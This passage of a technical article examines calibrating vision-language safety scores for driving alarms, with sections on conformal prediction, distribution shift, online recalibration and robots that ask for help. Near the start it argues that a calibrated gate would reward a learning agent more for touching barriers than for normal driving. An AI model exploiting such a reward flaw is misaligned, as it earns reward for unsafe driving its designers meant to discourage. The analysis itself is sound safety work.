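| L2, contact | 0.0144 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| L2, no contact | 0.0195 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Calibration moves the centre to the middle of the ordinary frames' margins. Most contact frames then have margins below the centre, including all 83 on L1 and 70.6% of the 269 on L2. Subtracting the centre from these margins gives negative numbers, which the absolute value makes positive.

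A high gate on contact frames would be useful in a contact detector, but in training it raises the bonus for safe-looking driving, because the gate multiplies that bonus. The safe score hardly varies, so the bonus is always about 0.063 times the gate.

At the median margins on L1, the default gate gives a bonus of about 0.033 on a contact frame and 0.051 on an ordinary one. Calibration changes these to about 0.041 and 0.001, so the learner would be rewarded more for touching a barrier than for driving normally. This is an inference from the published formulas and medians. Tetteh and Fleming report the reversed ranking but do not discuss its effect on the bonus.

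The effect on training may be small, because only about 1% of L2 frames involved contact and the learner also receives a separate penalty for each of them. The effect also depends on the buffer. The centres in the table came from the same frames used to test the gate, while the centres used in training came from random driving and varied widely. But the gate still orders the contact and ordinary frames the wrong way for a reward. A one-sided gate, σ(s(m − c)), would keep the right order, with values on L1 of 0.18 for the contact frame and 0.51 for the ordinary one.

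The calibrated gate is not a good contact detector either. On L1, simply reversing the margin gives an AUC of 0.87, better than the gate's 0.82. A threshold that catches 90% of L1 contact frames flags more than 3,700 of the 25,000 frames, and only 75 of those flagged, fewer than 2%, involve contact.

The absolute value also hid a problem in the theory. In June, Tetteh and Fleming called the gate Bayes-optimal, relying on a model in which the probability of danger rises with the margin. But a higher margin means a better fit to the safe prompts. In September, they dropped the claim, writing that the rule sets the gate's scale but does not calibrate a probability.

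### Collecting normal frames on a real vehicle

A simulated car can safely steer and accelerate at random for 500 frames, but a real car on a road cannot. An engineer would have to recalibrate on frames from a human driver or from the finished controller, and that choice affects the result. For example, with s at 320, a gate centred on the lowest of the three policies' medians from the MetaDrive Easy videos would be almost fully open for the other two policies.

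Recalibrating on unlabelled frames can also make danger look normal. If an engineer collects the frames on a crowded street where cars repeatedly pass too close to cyclists, those scenes help set the centre. A few unusual frames have little effect on a median, but it cannot correct for a hazard that appears in most of the frames.

This method can therefore remove a constant shift caused by a camera, provided the old and new frames show similar driving. Recording one drive with both cameras would measure that shift more reliably, also without labels, but it would not show whether danger can be detected from either camera's score.

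### Setting a threshold with labelled hazards

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. To limit missed hazards, an engineer can record n hazards, write down the margin for each and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest margin, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of hazards that the system may miss. The alarm sounds when a new margin is at or below the threshold.

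With 19 hazards and α at 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 margins. The system misses a new hazard only if its margin is above that threshold. If the new hazard comes from the same conditions as the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest margin, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 20. The rule does not require the scores to be accurate probabilities.

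With only 18 hazards, k would be 19, but there is no 19th margin. The rule then gives an infinite threshold, and the alarm sounds all the time. The same arithmetic gives the minimum number of examples for other error rates:

| Allowed miss rate | Minimum number of independent hazards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

The 5% miss rate is an average over many possible sets of 19 hazards, so a particular set may contain only obvious hazards and produce a threshold that is too low. With 19 independent hazards, there is about a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true miss rate exceeds 5%. Using the highest margin among 59 hazards as the threshold reduces that chance to just under 5%.

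The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the margin were unrelated to danger, an alarm that caught 95% of hazards would also go off on about 95% of ordinary frames. FormulaOne-L2 is a less extreme case. About 29% of its contact frames had margins above the median for all frames, so a threshold that caught 95% of contact frames would have to be above that median and would flag more than half of all frames. With a poor score, conformal prediction can achieve the guaranteed catch rate only by producing so many alarms that the system is useless.

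An engineer can instead calibrate on safe driving to limit false alarms. Gu and colleagues did this for SAFE, using successful robot runs. Safe runs are much easier to collect, but limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed hazards.

### Why frames from one drive are not separate examples

The rule requires exchangeability, meaning that the examples could appear in any order without changing their joint distribution. Frames from one drive don't meet this requirement. At 25 frames a second, 19 consecutive frames cover less than a second, perhaps during a single approach to one barrier, and may all have nearly the same margin. The 269 contact frames from FormulaOne-L2 came from only 25 episodes, driven by five policies, so they provide at most 25 independent examples.

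Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied this problem with software agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. At each step, conformal prediction gives the agent a set of possible next moves that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The agent can continue if the set contains one move and can ask for help if it contains more.

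When the researchers treated every step as a separate example, coverage fell short of the 90% target. In new buildings, an agent called DUET had the correct move in its set at 85% of steps. Even if coverage at each step is on target, the agent can still go wrong somewhere on the route. If each step had a 95% chance of being covered, and the steps were independent, the chance of covering all 20 steps of a route would be only 36%.

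The method divides each step's score by (2 minus the agent's highest action probability), which allows larger sets when the agent is unsure. It then keeps only the worst step's score for each route. Because it compares whole routes, the steps within a route may depend on one another. DUET's coverage per step rose to 96.5%, which met the target, partly because the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

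An engineer could calibrate a vehicle alarm the same way, by recording 19 uneventful drives and keeping the lowest margin from each. If the alarm sounds only below the lowest of these 19 values, a new drive of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. To limit misses as well, the engineer would need 19 separate hazards and the lowest margin from each while there was still time to brake.

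Comparing the two limits shows whether the score is good enough. Suppose the threshold must be at most 0.012 to meet the false-alarm limit, but at least 0.016 to catch enough hazards. No threshold meets both conditions, so recalibration cannot solve the problem. The engineer must find a better score or accept more errors.

Collecting the hazards is the hardest part. Even at the Ford van's failure rate in the stop-sign trials, observing 999 failures would take about 4,000 trials, and a safer vehicle would need many more. Engineers can stage some hazards on a closed track, but the guarantee then applies only to hazards that resemble the staged ones.

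### When the new site differs from the calibration data

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases come from different conditions. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tests how well conformal prediction works under such a change with CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Sharma and Dutta set the threshold on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested it on sketches of the same kinds. For each image, the method returned a set of labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time.

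Overall coverage fell modestly, to about 86% for all three models, but coverage for the worst class was zero, so the sets never included the correct label for sketches of that object. Between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, almost none would fall that low by chance if the method were working properly.

A hazard alarm's overall detection rate could hide the same problem. If 96% of hazards are vehicles and 4% are pedestrians, an alarm that catches 99% of the vehicles and none of the pedestrians still catches 95% of all hazards.

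Setting a separate threshold for each class on the photographs did not help. Sharma and Dutta found that these thresholds were almost unrelated to the ones needed for sketches, and that about 55% of classes needed a looser one. CLIP could recognise a class well in photographs but often miss it in sketches, so an engineer could not have identified the weak classes from the photographs.

They then tried several repairs on CLIP, with a target of 90%:

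| Method | Data from the new setting | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% |
| Separate threshold for each class, set on photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% |
| Separate threshold for each class, set on sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% |

Conf-OT is the closest of these to recalibrating a vehicle with unlabelled frames. It almost restored average coverage but did not improve coverage for the worst class. Labelled sketches helped, but 15 per class raised the worst class's coverage only to about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the method had to return every possible label.

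Setting a stricter coverage target did not make up for the lack of labeled data. With a target of 99.9%, worst-class coverage rose only to 31%, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 possible labels. Larger models were more accurate, but in all three model families the share of classes with coverage below 70% stayed between 10% and 13%.

Sharma and Dutta got better results when the system could reject difficult images. With CLIP, they kept only images whose set had five labels or fewer, and the set included the correct label for 88% of these. But only 47% of the images met that limit, and a car that slowed down or called for help on the other 53% would be impractical in ordinary traffic.

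These tests used objects in still images and did not measure harm. Sketches also differ from photographs more than one road camera usually differs from another, so the size of the failure may not carry over to driving. Still, the results show that a good overall rate is not enough evidence that an alarm works for every hazard.

### Adapting the threshold to the situation

Changes are easier to handle when they affect only the mix of known conditions, as when a site has more rain than the calibration data but no new kind of weather. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a method for such changes that does not need to know which domain each image came from. In 100 test environments with images from 26 domains, the method reached its target of 95% coverage in most environments, while standard conformal prediction fell short in a significant number.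 But if the calibration data contain no snow, reweighting the existing examples cannot show how the model scores snow.

*Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA* uses information from the car's planning software. If the planner is uncertain, or if its chosen path keeps changing, the scene may be difficult even when the VLM is confident. The method gives more weight to calibration examples from similar situations when it sets the threshold. On 16,655 questions about Waymo driving scenes, it improved coverage for all six VLMs in the range of VLM uncertainty where coverage was lowest. It also raised average coverage of the worst groups and made the answer sets only modestly larger.

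The method makes promising use of information a car already has, but it helps less when the planner and the VLM make the same mistake. If neither detects a ladder on the road, the planned path will be steady and the planner's uncertainty will appear low, so the method will not become more cautious.

### Recalibrating while the vehicle drives

Online methods change the threshold during use. Gibbs and Candès proposed a standard version, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. After each case, it updates the error rate used to set the next threshold:

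new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which makes the alarm more sensitive. Each hazard caught raises α by 0.0005, so catching 19 hazards offsets one miss. Over a long period, the average error rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

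The method suits problems in which the correct answer is easy to obtain soon after the prediction. A delivery company, for example, can compare each predicted arrival time with the actual one. But operators of a hazard alarm may discover a miss only after a collision. A correct alarm is also hard to confirm, because if the car brakes and no collision follows, the alarm may have been false or the braking may have prevented the collision.

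Counting quiet drives as successes would be dangerous because it would make the alarm less sensitive without testing it on any hazards. Each quiet drive would raise α by 0.0005, so 200 of them would raise α from 5% to 15%. Updates should therefore use only confirmed hazards and near misses, but these may be too rare for the threshold to adapt in time.

A running median of the margin needs no labels but can adapt too much. If the median covers the last 500 frames, or 20 seconds, a car that follows a lorry with a loose load for half a minute will treat that view as normal. A slower update reduces this risk but takes longer to correct for a real change in the camera. It is safer to use the running median to detect drift and have an engineer check the cause before changing the threshold.

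### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also use a VLM as a verifier, to check whether a planned action is safe or a completed one worked. For a yes-or-no question, a conformal prediction set can contain "yes", "no" or both. If it contains both, the robot can stop and ask a person. Calibration makes this rule less arbitrary than a confidence threshold chosen by hand, although a robot with a weak verifier will ask for help constantly.

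KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, uses this principle for robots that plan with a language model. Feliren and colleagues explain that it calibrates on the least confident step of a fixed plan, and that the size of the prediction set determines when the robot asks for help.

Feliren and colleagues tested help requests with DUET in simulation. Without help, DUET completed 71.2% of its routes. It completed 76.9% when it asked for help at 6.4% of steps, and 91.1% when it asked at 32.3%. The helper was a program that knew the whole building and always gave the correct move, so a person would probably help less. The researchers also used the test routes to try different limits, instead of choosing one beforehand.

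The coverage guarantee does not apply to these assisted routes because each intervention takes the agent somewhere it might not have gone alone, which changes the images it sees next. Mahato and Ren found a related problem with OpenVLA, whose failure probe became less accurate when the robot responded to its warnings. Engineers therefore need to test the alarm and the response together.

New buildings caused problems even without a helper. When Feliren and colleagues randomly split routes from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, coverage missed the target in five of the six combinations of agent and dataset.

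Recalibrating a verifier's confidence has limits too. Qwen's confidence was far higher than its accuracy on Mammen and colleagues' driving questions, and an engineer could scale the confidence down to match. But glare lowered its accuracy but not its confidence, so the scaled confidence could again be too high in glare. Scaling all the confidence values down together also would not show which answers were wrong.

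### A procedure for each deployment

The evidence supports recalibrating an onboard alarm in this order:

1. Fix the model version, prompts, camera, mounting, image processing and controller.
2. Record ordinary drives in all the conditions in which the vehicle will work. Limiting false alarms to one drive in 20 takes at least 19 separate drives, and one in 100 takes at least 99.
3. Collect staged hazards and near misses, and count events instead of frames. If pedestrians, cyclists and stationary vehicles each need a miss rate of at most 5%, each group needs at least 19 events.
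4. Check that hazards have lower margins than ordinary driving while there is still time to brake. If they do not, stop, because a new threshold cannot repair the score.
5. Set the centre, scale and threshold. Keep the sign of the margin, so that unusually safe-looking frames and unusually dangerous ones do not get the same value.
6. Test the result on separate drives and hazards that played no part in setting it. Report misses for each type of hazard as well as overall.

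This is far more work than setting up the Ford van, which had no danger threshold. It may still be practical for a fleet that uses the same camera and controller on similar roads. For a single vehicle at an unusual site, collecting enough examples of hazards could take more effort than the alarm is worth.

Engineers should repeat the procedure after a change to any item in the first step, or when the vehicle moves to roads or weather that the recordings do not cover. They should also track the median margin and the alarm rate during normal use, and investigate a sudden change in either. Steady values do not prove that the alarm still works, because a dirty lens could leave the median unchanged while making pedestrians harder to detect. Regularly driving towards a soft dummy on a closed track would test the alarm directly.

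A new threshold also needs fresh testing, even when the rest of the software stays the same. On FormulaOne-L2, raising the threshold by about 0.005, from 0.0144 to 0.0195, would increase the share of contact frames caught from 50% to about 71%, but the alarm would then flag half of all frames. Engineers can check the effect by replaying recorded drives, as they would for a new prompt. If the alarm controls the brakes, they also need to drive the vehicle again, because a recording cannot show what would happen after the car brakes.
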